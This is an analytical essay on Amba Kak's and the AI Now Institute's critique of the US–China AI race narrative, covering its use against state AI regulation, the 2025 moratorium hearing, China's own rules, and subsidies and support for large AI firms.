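# Amba Kak's critique of the US–China AI race narrative

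## Who Amba Kak is and what she argues

Amba Kak is a technology-policy lawyer and co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a US institute that studies artificial intelligence and concentrated power. She and her colleagues argue that talk of an "AI arms race" between the United States and China benefits the largest American technology companies more than the American public. They say companies and officials invoke the race to resist regulation and, increasingly, to get money and other help from government. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) make the case most fully in *Artificial Power*, a book-length report on the AI industry that AI Now published in June 2025.

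Kak studied law in India and at Oxford. According to the AI Now Institute's biography page, *Amba Kak*, she advised India's telecommunications regulator on net neutrality, then worked on global policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Until 2022 she was Senior Advisor on AI at the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces antitrust and consumer-protection law.

Her main subject is consolidation, the concentration of a market and its inputs in a few firms. In AI the scarcest input is compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run models. TIME's *Amba Kak* reported that in the spring of 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading, Kak expected AI to concentrate power further in a handful of Big Tech firms rather than unsettle them. She still spoke in those terms in an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate*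 (2026), where she called for rules aimed at the business model of technology companies and said the time of looking to their chief executives for answers to social and political questions had passed.

Those remarks are hers alone, and they are not about China. She has developed the China argument mostly in texts she co-wrote. She also testified in her own name at a House hearing in May 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of AI-specific laws.

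### The race narrative

The race narrative is the claim, used to justify policy, that the US and China are competing for AI leadership and the US must win. It has a descriptive half (there is a contest, and losing it would be very bad) and a practical half (therefore government should spend money, permit certain activities, or hold off from regulating). Someone can accept the description and reject the policies, and much of the later dispute is about how well the description supports the policies.

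American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published in 2026. That year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. US defense and technology circles noticed at once. In a sponsored magazine article, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

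In February 2019, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a Washington think tank, reported that China's leaders wanted both world leadership and self-reliance in AI, and that Chinese officials had begun to voice worry about arms-race dynamics. In December, CNAS (2019) urged the United States to respond as it had to the space race, partly because the leading country could shape how the rest of the world uses AI. Arms-race language had reached electoral politics by then. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) quoted the presidential candidate Andrew Yang telling a debate audience that the US was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now." Pascal and Hwang thought a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better, so AI Now was not alone in objecting to the metaphor.

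Official backing followed in March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, approved a 750-page report. According to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), the commission warned that the US lead had shrunk to a few years and that China might overtake the US unless the government stepped in. The commission wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and related technology to certain countries. The Biden administration imposed broad controls of this kind in October 2022.

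After ChatGPT appeared, Transformer reports, some officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. Definitions vary, but AGI generally means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. If the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance, slowing China's access to chips looked urgent. The Trump administration still saw AI as a race but defined winning differently. David Sacks, then its AI czar, described victory as a world that runs on American technology, which argues for selling chips widely. Race advocates (the officials, companies and analysts who hold that the contest is real and should shape US policy) therefore disagree about what it requires. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls, while the chipmaker Nvidia calls them misguided.

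### How the argument changed between 2019 and 2025

AI Now first discussed the subject briefly, in a long annual review. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), which Kak wrote with fifteen others, is largely about tenants, workers and activists resisting particular uses of AI. According to the institute's later summary, the report already made two claims about China, that race talk built support in both parties for faster AI development and that it helped to push back against calls for slower development and stronger legal protections. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute and co-wrote the report, was blunter in a press interview excerpted in AI Now Institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*, calling the China argument "a really convenient narrative" for an industry under criticism.

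In May 2021, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak published *China in Global Tech Discourse*, a short essay introducing a series on Western ideas about Chinese technology. They wrote that people increasingly used the arms-race frame to justify expanding large companies' AI capabilities and to fend off work calling for "restraint, reflection, and regulation." They objected to treating any check on an American company as helping China. They also wanted both Chinese and American actors held accountable for rights violations, and said that arguments over whose abuses were worse distracted from that.

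The AI Now Institute first made the argument in full in a 2023 essay, written in an institutional "we." The essay covers antitrust, data privacy and industrial policy. Industrial policy is government support for a chosen industry through money, purchasing, permits, land, energy or trade rules. The institute's central observation was that the race had gone from an occasional talking point to an idea backed by organizations. Schmidt's commission closed in October 2021, and a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, opened that month with the same leadership and stated goals. The institute argued that such bodies taught Washington to regard AI systems and the companies that make them as "strategic national assets" rather than commercial products. A House Judiciary subcommittee included the essay in the record of a hearing on April 2, 2025.

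The institute then began to focus on government support. In March 2024 it published *AI Nationalism(s)*, a collection on industrial policy in several countries. Kak and Sarah Myers West wrote the chapter on the American approach.

*Artificial Power* combined these arguments a year later. Its first chapter, AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), has a section titled "AI Arms Race 2.0: From Deregulation to Industrial Policy," in which Kak and her two co-authors divide the history of the race narrative into phases. From the mid-2010s, they write, industry used the race mainly to hold off regulation, including a federal data-protection law and a package of antitrust bills. In the two years before the report, the race also became a justification for direct investment, subsidies and export controls, on the grounds that the progress of the dominant AI firms is in the national interest. They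 call this later phase the "AI arms race 2.0." They trace its core measures to the Biden administration's executive order on AI, national security memorandum and chip controls, and say that Donald Trump then dropped the conditions Biden had attached.

The AI Now Institute's earlier writing doesn't fit neatly into these phases. In 2023 it had already called the race perhaps the "single most productive argument" behind new government funding for AI and semiconductors. By 2025, mostly the emphasis and scale had changed, along with the attention given to export controls, which the 2023 essay hardly discusses.

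### The argument in four premises

Neither Kak nor her co-authors set the case out as a numbered argument. Reconstructed from these texts, it runs as follows.

1. The people who promote the race narrative are largely people who gain from it.
2. They invoke it to block regulation and to obtain state support.
3. The policies that result favor the largest firms.
4. Those policies do not serve the public or the national interest as their backers claim.

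Conclusion: the race should not settle AI policy.

Premise 1 goes back to the 2019 report, which, according to the institute's later summary, found that the loudest voices were "predominantly" from the technology industry and the US defense establishment. The 2025 report likewise attributes the narrative mainly to "industry-motivated actors." The evidence is a list of prominent speakers, with Schmidt near the top, rather than a count, so "largely" remains a judgment. Mixed cases are easy to find. For example, a technology executive and an analyst of national-security decisions together wrote an early warning about China overtaking the US, an essay published by Harvard's Belfer Center.

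The narrative could be true even if everyone promoting it stood to profit, just as a roofer who gains from reporting a leak may be right about the leak. Suppose a company would warn of a Chinese lead whether or not China had one. In probability terms, the warning is then about as likely to be heard if it is false as if it is true, so a listener should leave their earlier estimate about where it was. Premise 1 can cancel the weight of an interested party's word, but it is no evidence that the word is false. Determining whether China is close behind requires evidence about China itself.

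Critics on Kak's side accept that some of the concerns behind the race narrative are real. Whittaker and colleagues said in 2021 that they wanted to separate "legitimate concerns from ungrounded bluster," which presumes that some are legitimate. Transformer, in an article hostile to the narrative, allows that some of its advocates are sincere and have real worries. Critics also have an interest in the debate, since AI Now exists to challenge concentrated corporate power and a weaker race narrative would help it do so, but that is no reason to think its analysis is wrong.

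The plainest passage for premise 2 is the end of the "2.0" section, where the AI Now Institute authors conclude that firms use the arms race "both to avert regulation and to court investment." The public record can confirm or refute this claim about firms' conduct. The claim does not by itself show that anyone did wrong, since a company that correctly warned that a proposed law would give a hostile government an advantage would be helping lawmakers.

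Both of the longer texts support premise 3. The 2023 essay ends by predicting that treating AI as a strategic national asset would strengthen the largest technology companies and eventually protect them from structural regulation, the kind that changes how a market is organized. In 2025 Kak and her co-authors warned that public investment in AI infrastructure would create "a path dependency toward continued dominance by large AI firms." But they also noted that export controls close a large market to American chip sellers and had left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy," so they called the new phase a double-edged sword for some companies. Since Nvidia is among the largest firms, premise 3 holds better for subsidies and light regulation than for trade restrictions.

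The argument depends mostly on premise 4. A race advocate could accept the first three premises and still defend the policy, because a policy that enriches a few companies can be worth having, as a wartime order for aircraft might be. The 2025 authors answer that the current approach "will ultimately undermine, rather than strengthen, our national security." They liken it to the bailouts of banks and carmakers, but say the AI market is more speculative and its value to the public "unproven." "Unproven" is too weak to support the premise, because a benefit nobody has yet demonstrated may still arrive. They also dispute that a country must choose between regulating and winning. Well-made rules, they argue, can encourage innovation by keeping a market open to new entrants. If so, a country that gives up regulation to stay ahead may lose some of the innovation that kept it ahead.

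## How the race is used against AI regulation

Companies often lobby in public, so anyone can check premise 2, the claim that they invoke China to stop regulation. The record goes back at least to April 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He said that if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." Transformer points out that two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government.

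In 2022, Congress was considering a federal privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. That September, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that the bill could make American companies less competitive when the US was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI," as the AI Now Institute recorded in 2023. In 2024, California legislators took up SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

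By 2025, campaigns over state law regularly used the argument. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead." OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, according to Transformer. In some of those proposals OpenAI asked for government help, such as faster data-center construction, but it also wanted looser copyright restrictions on training data. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to back candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain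 global AI superiority."

Lobbyists do use the race narrative against AI regulation, but it is harder to tell how common this is relative to their other arguments. The Transformer article rests largely on a study that its author was then preparing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. By October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) was citing the study under the title "When the chips are down." According to the article, the study traces how the industry has used the race narrative to advance its policy agenda. Such a history can establish a pattern, but measuring the share of lobbying that involves China would require a count across a sample of lobbying.

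Other research suggests that China is one argument among several. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's 2023–24 hearings on AI, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to rivalry between countries. But the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a summary of research on corporate influence, lists the dominant narratives as "regulation stifles innovation" and complaints about red tape. The China argument may be mostly an extension of those narratives, adding that slower innovation helps China. If so, the industry would still have most of its case against regulation without it.

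None of these episodes reveals motive. Zuckerberg may have wanted customers in China and also feared Chinese companies, even though his jog makes his alarm in 2018 look convenient.

There is also little evidence that the race argument sways policymakers. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers who favor AI regulation change their position when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine. In the same article, Hashim infers that experienced lobbyists talk about China so much "because it works." But Andreessen is a poor judge of his own persuasiveness, and lobbyists also repeat arguments that fail. The fate of the bills also points to other causes. Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, but in his veto message he objected mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.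 Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Republican, said that the House's Democratic leadership blocked the 2022 privacy bill after it got through committee, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the transcript of a May 21, 2025, hearing.

### Kak and Thierer before Congress

Kak testified at that hearing, a week after Republicans on the committee voted to put the ten-year moratorium into a large tax and spending bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce and Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst also testified. All three wanted national rules rather than differing state ones, and Thierer and Heather explicitly backed the moratorium.

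Kak's opening statement was mostly about people whom AI had already harmed. She described a 14-year-old in Orlando who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. She also described automated systems that had cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. She said state legislators were responding to harms like these. About half of their proposals dealt with deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video), and others required companies to tell people when AI was involved in decisions about their health care, education or work. The moratorium would wipe out such rules with no federal ones to replace them. Victims would then depend on slow and expensive lawsuits, and some harms, as she said of the boy's death, cannot be remedied afterwards. She said the only substitute was a reassurance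 that Congress would act later, and that its record "does not inspire confidence."

Thierer replied that existing law already covers AI. He quoted Biden-era regulators and the Massachusetts attorney general to support his point that laws against discrimination and deceptive business practices apply whatever technology the offender uses. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's AI task force, added that the moratorium would let states keep enforcing any law that did not specifically target AI. Kak disagreed, saying that if general rules were enough, companies would not be producing so many applications that exploit children.

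Who is right depends on the law in question. A swindler who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money commits fraud with or without an AI statute, so the moratorium would have done that victim little harm. But a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may have a good discrimination claim and never learn that an algorithm was involved, and general law may not require the employer to disclose it. A ban on AI-specific rules most affects this kind of disclosure requirement. State attorneys general enforce the general statutes Thierer was relying on, yet according to Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, 40 of them had just written to Congress in defense of state AI laws.

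Thierer also argued that American developers risked being squeezed between European regulation and a "Sacramento effect" of state mandates, which would undercut the country's efforts to stay ahead of China. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, and a small developer might face hundreds of conflicting definitions and duties. Some Democrats shared his worry, above all Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had signed the first broad state AI law in the country and later endorsed a moratorium.

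The argument holds only if state rules raise costs, those costs noticeably slow American AI, and the delay is large enough to matter against China. Witnesses at the hearing gave evidence mainly for the first condition. Even that evidence was limited, because most of the 1,000 bills were only proposals. When Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked for figures on the effect of conflicting state laws, Heather cited an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one element of the European Union's AI Act. Heather said he didn't know of good data on the Colorado law because it was too early. No witness estimated how much ground the US would lose to China.

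Kak also had no figures for her argument that state enforcement helps the industry by driving out "snake-oil salesmen" who would otherwise scare off investors, though it is plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* addresses the comparison the witnesses skipped, and argues that safety rules would not make the US lose its lead, partly because American companies have about ten times as much compute as China. That is a reasonable answer to fears about safety testing of large models, but it applies less to Thierer's patchwork, whose costs fall on thousands of businesses that build on those models.

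### The argument from Europe

Supporters of the moratorium had little evidence from the states, so they used Europe as their example. Heather cited the Draghi report, a critical review that European officials had requested, and said it attributed Europe's difficulty in competing to burdensome regulation. Thierer quoted a newspaper's claim that European businesses spend 40 percent of their IT budgets on complying with regulations.

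Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought this got the history wrong. She said the US had invested heavily in basic science since the Second World War, welcomed skilled immigrants, and made it easy for failed founders to start again after bankruptcy. Europe had done less of all this, and she said research suggested these differences explained more of the gap than technology regulation did.

Bhargava's answer was the most useful, since his firm invests in both places and has backed Anthropic as well as the French AI company Mistral. He agreed that Europe has structural problems, including fragmented markets and 24 official languages, but said regulation had done damage too. He said European auditors had asked some of his firm's companies for material on three models, and more than a year later the companies had heard almost nothing back. In the end he told Trahan it was fair to say that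 many factors, not regulation alone, had held Europe back.

The timing supports Trahan's position. The EU's AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, and companies were still waiting for its compliance deadlines when the subcommittee met, so the Act cannot have caused a gap that was already decades old. Europe's main privacy law took effect in 2018, long after Google, Apple and Facebook had become giants. Either law could still be widening the gap, and a year without a response from an auditor is the kind of delay that would widen it.

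Kak asked what any of this had to do with the states. She said Colorado's law requires basic disclosures and impact assessments in high-stakes settings and does not continue the European model. Heather thought the proposals from Colorado and several other states resembled Europe's approach, with some reason, because European law also applies many of its requirements only to uses it classes as high-risk. But a similar structure doesn't make the burden equal, and the argument about China depends only on the burden.

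### China's own rules

AI Now has also long answered the competitive argument by pointing out that China regulates too. In a 2023 essay, the institute objected to American claims that companies in China can do as they like with personal data. Those claims overlook a growing body of Chinese law. But the institute acknowledged the Chinese state's record of surveillance and said that having privacy laws didn't guarantee meaningful enforcement. Kak had already worked on the subject, co-writing a 2021 memo for a Yale research center about data policy in China, India and the European Union.

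China's basic privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, took effect in November 2021. It limits automated decision-making and unfair differences in how people are treated, according to *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues that covers Chinese rules through May 2026. The US still had no comprehensive federal privacy law when Kak testified.

Opponents of regulation have also cited China as an example of too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* reports that one speaker at the 2023–24 Senate hearings cautioned against copying China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. China thus appears in American debates both as a country with too few rules and as one with too many, and both descriptions are used to argue for less regulation. Both can be accurate, since a government can censor chatbots strictly while leaving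 companies free to exploit data, so anyone comparing the two countries needs to specify which rules they mean.

At the May 2025 hearing, Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, noted that China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt companies, universities and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. She asked whether American developers could count on the same certainty. Thierer talked about DeepSeek and other Chinese competitors and did not answer her directly.

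Harshbarger's point weakens AI Now's comparison on frontier research. Under that exemption, a Chinese lab can train and test a model outside the 2023 measures until it offers a service to the public, so the measures are little evidence of how fast the lab can move before then. Her point supports the moratorium less, because most of the state laws Kak was defending also apply where AI reaches the public, as with deepfakes or automated decisions about patients and job applicants, and leave unreleased research alone. Her comparison works better against SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers before release.

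Chinese rules in 2026 both restrict and encourage AI development. Jernite and colleagues report that filing requirements and official campaigns over online content shape both training data and what deployed systems may produce. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), described registration and censorship requirements as well as quiet supervision of AI labs. If officials supervise labs informally, the written exemption for research makes Chinese developers look freer than they are. But the government now lets companies import foreign data into China, process it and send it out again without meeting the privacy law's requirements, a concession meant to attract business to Chinese data centers.

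China's system also lends some support to Thierer's complaint about patchwork regulation. Jernite and colleagues explain that Chinese local rules are invalid where they contradict national ones, so companies there worry less about conflicting regulations. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, sees less of a contrast because Chinese local governments experiment with AI policy too, and both countries show signs of moving toward fragmented regulation. But even if China's system is more uniform, that is an argument for a national law. Kak also wanted federal privacy rules, as a floor that states could build on. The moratorium would have removed state rules before national ones were in place.

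### The moratorium and its successors

The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it the day after the hearing. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition, because an attempted compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it. Still, supporters' argument to Congress that state laws would help China failed to keep the moratorium in the bill.

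The Trump administration kept trying to limit state AI regulation. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, discouraged such regulation in the name of American dominance. In November, while Republicans in Congress looked for a way to attach an override of state laws to the annual defense bill, Trump wrote that China would easily catch up in the race without a single federal standard. The override failed as well. On December 11 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with adversaries. The president cannot repeal state laws by himself, and Congress had twice declined to override them.

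The states continued to legislate. In May 2026 the Brussels think tank CERRE (2026) reported that several, most notably California and New York, had enacted AI laws and that the conflict with Washington was unresolved. In June *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) described the administration as still attempting to block state and local regulation. The historian Niall Ferguson, who supported neither side in the Kak–Thierer exchange, wrote the same month that the federal government had resisted state initiatives and "punted responsibility to Congress", and he saw no meaningful regulation of either the corporate or the superpower race (Ferguson, 2026). Kak had objected in May 2025 that the federal government wanted to remove the states' rules before writing its own, and a year later it still had not written them.

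## How the race is used to support subsidies and large firms

Government help for AI companies has grown alongside the campaign against regulation, and race advocates often defend both in the same words. In passages spread over the first chapter of *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute explains how that help turns into market power. Put in order, the passages describe five steps.

1. AI companies chose to improve their models mainly by making them bigger, which takes enormous amounts of compute. A handful of firms already controlled most of it.
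2. Officials come to see AI as a strategic asset, so they treat the growth of the leading firms as a national goal.
3. Government offers money, land, energy and contracts. Firms that can build on a huge scale are best placed to use them.
4. Those firms grow until their failure would hurt people who never bought an AI product. When the report appeared, seven technology companies made up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American stocks.
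5. Officials become reluctant to regulate the firms strictly or let them collapse.

In AI Now Institute's *What If Tech Execs Don't Really Need All These Data Centers*, Myers West gave a commercial explanation for the choice to build bigger models, in which China plays no part: companies with cloud businesses had dominated AI research for a decade, and they could bear the cost of very large models better than smaller competitors. AI would probably be concentrated even without talk of a race in Washington, but the race gives officials a reason to put public resources behind firms that are already ahead.

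AI Now also cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The institute says the program failed to meet its own goals. The example serves as a warning about waste, but AI Now does not claim that the program left any company in control of the field.

### What the government gives, and who pays

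The Biden administration wanted data centers built quickly, but with conditions such as using renewable energy and complying with security measures. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for rapid American investment in AI to strengthen the country's position against China. Trump's officials kept the goal of building quickly but dropped these conditions. By the spring of 2025 the Department of Energy had selected sixteen federal sites for data centers, and Trump had signed an order to expand coal mining that cited the centers' demand for electricity.

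In her June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*, Myers West (2026) updated the list with a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centers. She also cited $1 billion in AI funding from the 2025 tax and spending law, partnerships at national laboratories with genomic data that companies could use commercially, and a program in which federal officials help AI companies make deals abroad.

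She called all of this subsidy, but the items differ in what they cost the public. Constellation, the plant's owner, has to repay the Three Mile Island loan, so the subsidy is the difference between the federal interest rate and what a private lender would have charged, plus the risk of default. A lease on federal land is a subsidy only if the rent is below the market rate. When the government buys something, taxpayers lose only if it overpays or the purchase is useless. Representative Obernolte told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing that he and his colleagues had wanted $500 million in the 2025 bill to bring AI into federal agencies, which is closer to a purchase than a gift.

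Permits cost the Treasury almost nothing, but faster approval can shift costs to a data center's neighbors. Myers West reported that wholesale electricity prices near data centers had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, but a family that pays more because of a data center is supporting it even if the government spends nothing.

The nuclear loan and the AI funding together equal less than a third of one percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026, which Myers West puts at about $700 billion. Tax rules probably matter more. The 2025 law also let businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, and few businesses buy as much equipment as these four. But any company can use that deduction, and Republicans wanted it long before the AI boom, so it is weak evidence of the race's influence.

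### Stargate

Stargate, a data-center venture that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, shows how easily private investment and public support can be confused. The partners planned to spend $500 billion, beginning with $100 billion. At the May 2025 hearing, Representative Harshbarger described it as a joint venture between private-sector leaders, and Thierer said nobody in Europe or even China was putting up that much money. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, of which only MGX is backed by a government, that of Abu Dhabi.

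AI Now describes Stargate inconsistently in *Artificial Power*. One passage gives it as an example of industrial policy that underwrites and attracts investment, but a few pages later the report counts the $500 billion among private investment plans. The second description fits the money better, since the announced sum was not a federal appropriation. Public support consisted of the president's promotion and any benefit Stargate gets from easier permits and expanded energy supply, which also help other data center builders. The promotion may have some financial value, because a lender could reasonably guess that the White House would not want such a project to fail, but that value is hard to estimate.

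The institute also says that Stargate "arguably cements monopoly dominance by a cartel of US-based firms." If so, the problem is that private companies are combining with official approval. Ending subsidies would do little about that, but antitrust enforcement might do more.

### The National AI Research Resource

AI Now's better example is the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of data and compute for researchers around the country that was meant to reduce consolidation in the AI industry. Schmidt's commission, in its final report, called consolidation a threat to American competitiveness and warned that AI startups had "narrowing paths to growth." The National Science Foundation and the White House science office then designed the resource, citing the commission.

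Kak, Myers West, Whittaker and Brittany Smith objected in a submission to the planners in October 2021, and the AI Now Institute repeated the argument in 2023. The argument was that the planners meant to rely on partnerships with companies, so in the short to medium term the government would almost certainly license the infrastructure from the same firms that already controlled it. For example, a university lab given $1 million for compute could train a model it could not afford before, so access would widen. But if the lab spent the money on servers that a large company still owned, and wrote its software to suit them, it would have a reason to stay with that company the next year.

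The director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which takes credit for the idea, saw no need for the government to build its own machines. He said cloud companies were already innovating and spending huge sums to keep their equipment current. This was a reasonable argument, since AI chips age quickly and a public computer might be outdated within a few years. But it did not address AI Now's complaint, which was about who would hold power afterwards.

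The pilot program that opened in January 2024 let researchers apply for time on publicly funded supercomputers and for resources contributed by companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia. AI Now was therefore right about the dependence on companies but had underestimated the public share. The program had begun partly as a counterweight to the largest firms, but later that year Biden made it part of the race by recasting it as a project for national competitiveness in a national security memorandum.

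### Defense work

Several companies that had avoided military work changed course in the same period. OpenAI amended its usage policy to allow military use. Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security work in November 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a ban on weapons and surveillance work that it had adopted after employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. Kak told the House subcommittee that the largest firms had repeatedly put profit ahead of national security and began professing patriotism once there were large federal contracts to win. Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has said that companies also use the race to avoid safety and security scrutiny of military AI, and win favors by promising unproven technologies.

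The companies' timing is consistent with Kak's reading, but also with a sincere change of mind, since much of Washington was growing more worried about China in those years. Defense contracts also go to companies other than the owners of compute. Palantir built its business on such work, and Anduril, a weapons maker that Bhargava's firm backed as a startup, competes for it too. The contracts give companies a strong motive to talk about China, but they are weaker evidence that race policy concentrates the market.

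### Antitrust and national security

Large firms have been more direct about China when defending their size. In April 2018, the Associated Press photographed the notes Zuckerberg brought to Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a breakup "strengthens Chinese companies." Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made a similar argument publicly a year later, adding that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies.

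By 2021 the argument had moved from competitiveness to security. That September the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a white paper against a set of House antitrust bills. The group objected that one bill would force large platforms to share data and connect their services with other organizations, including foreign ones, and that others would limit acquisitions by American firms but not by their foreign rivals. Former senior defense and intelligence officials sent a similar letter. Politico then found that all twelve signatories had ties to groups funded by or linked to large technology companies.

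Those ties are a reason to discount the signatories' authority, but whether their point about data holds depends on the text of the bill. Congress could have addressed that concern by excluding companies from hostile countries. The point about acquisitions is weaker, because it assumes that the country gains when a large firm buys a smaller one. Sometimes the country loses a competitor that would have forced the larger firm to improve.

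Biden had already taken the opposite side in a July 2021 executive order on competition, declaring that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies "is not the tolerance of domestic monopolization" but competition and innovation by firms of every size. Race advocates could have made a similar argument from the commission's own warning about consolidation. Sandberg's argument is also complicated by China's regulatory action against Alibaba and Tencent. Some scholars think Beijing was mainly reasserting control over private companies, but fear of weakening its national champions did not stop it from acting.

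The argument came up again after a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In June 2025 AI Now expected Google to reply that a breakup would damage national security, and worried that this could derail strong remedies. In September Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale, mainly because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He also gave weight to new competition from AI companies. He did bar exclusive distribution contracts and require Google to share some search data with competitors. Given his reasons, the ruling is poor evidence that arguments about China persuade judges.

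### Whether deregulation helps small firms

Supporters of the state-law moratorium disputed AI Now's claim that it would benefit large companies, saying it would help small ones instead. Obernolte told the hearing that large technology companies could cope with a thousand state laws, and that he wanted to protect "two innovators in a garage." Bhargava said that the digital-asset company he founded had to operate under different state rules and struggled against a larger competitor. It lacked the lawyers and compliance staff that he said big companies have in large numbers.

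This is a sound argument about fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $300,000, a startup with $1 million in revenue spends 30% of it on compliance, while the same expense would be negligible for Google. Heather added that small and medium-sized companies would build many of the useful applications, such as software for nurses or accountants.

Kak answered that small firms already depend on the large ones. The largest firms own the resources needed to build ever bigger AI, so they "play kingmaker" for smaller companies, controlling what those companies need to build a product and how they reach customers. She said lobbyists for the large developers also try to push responsibility for harm onto the smaller firms that use their models, though these firms often lack the information to find out what went wrong. In her view, disclosure rules for developers would help the smaller firms, and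 so would a federal privacy law, because it would limit large companies' ability to buy up rivals and data.

Bhargava thought newcomers had done better than Kak's description suggests. Few people had heard of OpenAI before November 2022, and he credited startups, not Big Tech, with the American lead. OpenAI's contracts support both views, because they show that a startup reached the front using other companies' machines. According to Myers West, it has agreed to buy $300 billion of compute from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. Purchases this large also make the suppliers dependent on OpenAI, since they have built their plans around its ability to pay. A small firm that rents a few servers has no such leverage, so Kak's description fits it much better.

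The two sides are describing different obstacles. A moratorium would spare a startup some legal bills, but it would not make compute cheaper or give the startup another route to customers. Legislators can also protect startups without a moratorium by exempting small companies or limiting a requirement to the largest developers.

### Race advocates against subsidies and chip controls

Thierer wants the US to win the race but does not want the government to pay for it. In *DeepSeek*, written testimony for an April House hearing, Thierer (2025) said China had caught up and called the contest an "AI Cold War." He dismissed "costly and poorly targeted industrial policy gimmicks" and wrote that America would not beat China by copying it. His own program includes open-source AI, skilled immigration, competitive energy markets and the moratorium.

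So belief in the race does not by itself lead to subsidies. An official who wants them must also show that public support would work better than an open market. AI Now noted in 2023 that many race advocates skip this step, praising American free enterprise over China's command economy while recommending industrial policy at home. Thierer avoids this contradiction because his policy would remove the subsidies, but it would also leave the leading firms in place. He told conservatives to stop "Big Tech" bashing, warned that a war against large AI companies would play to China's advantage, and praised Stargate.

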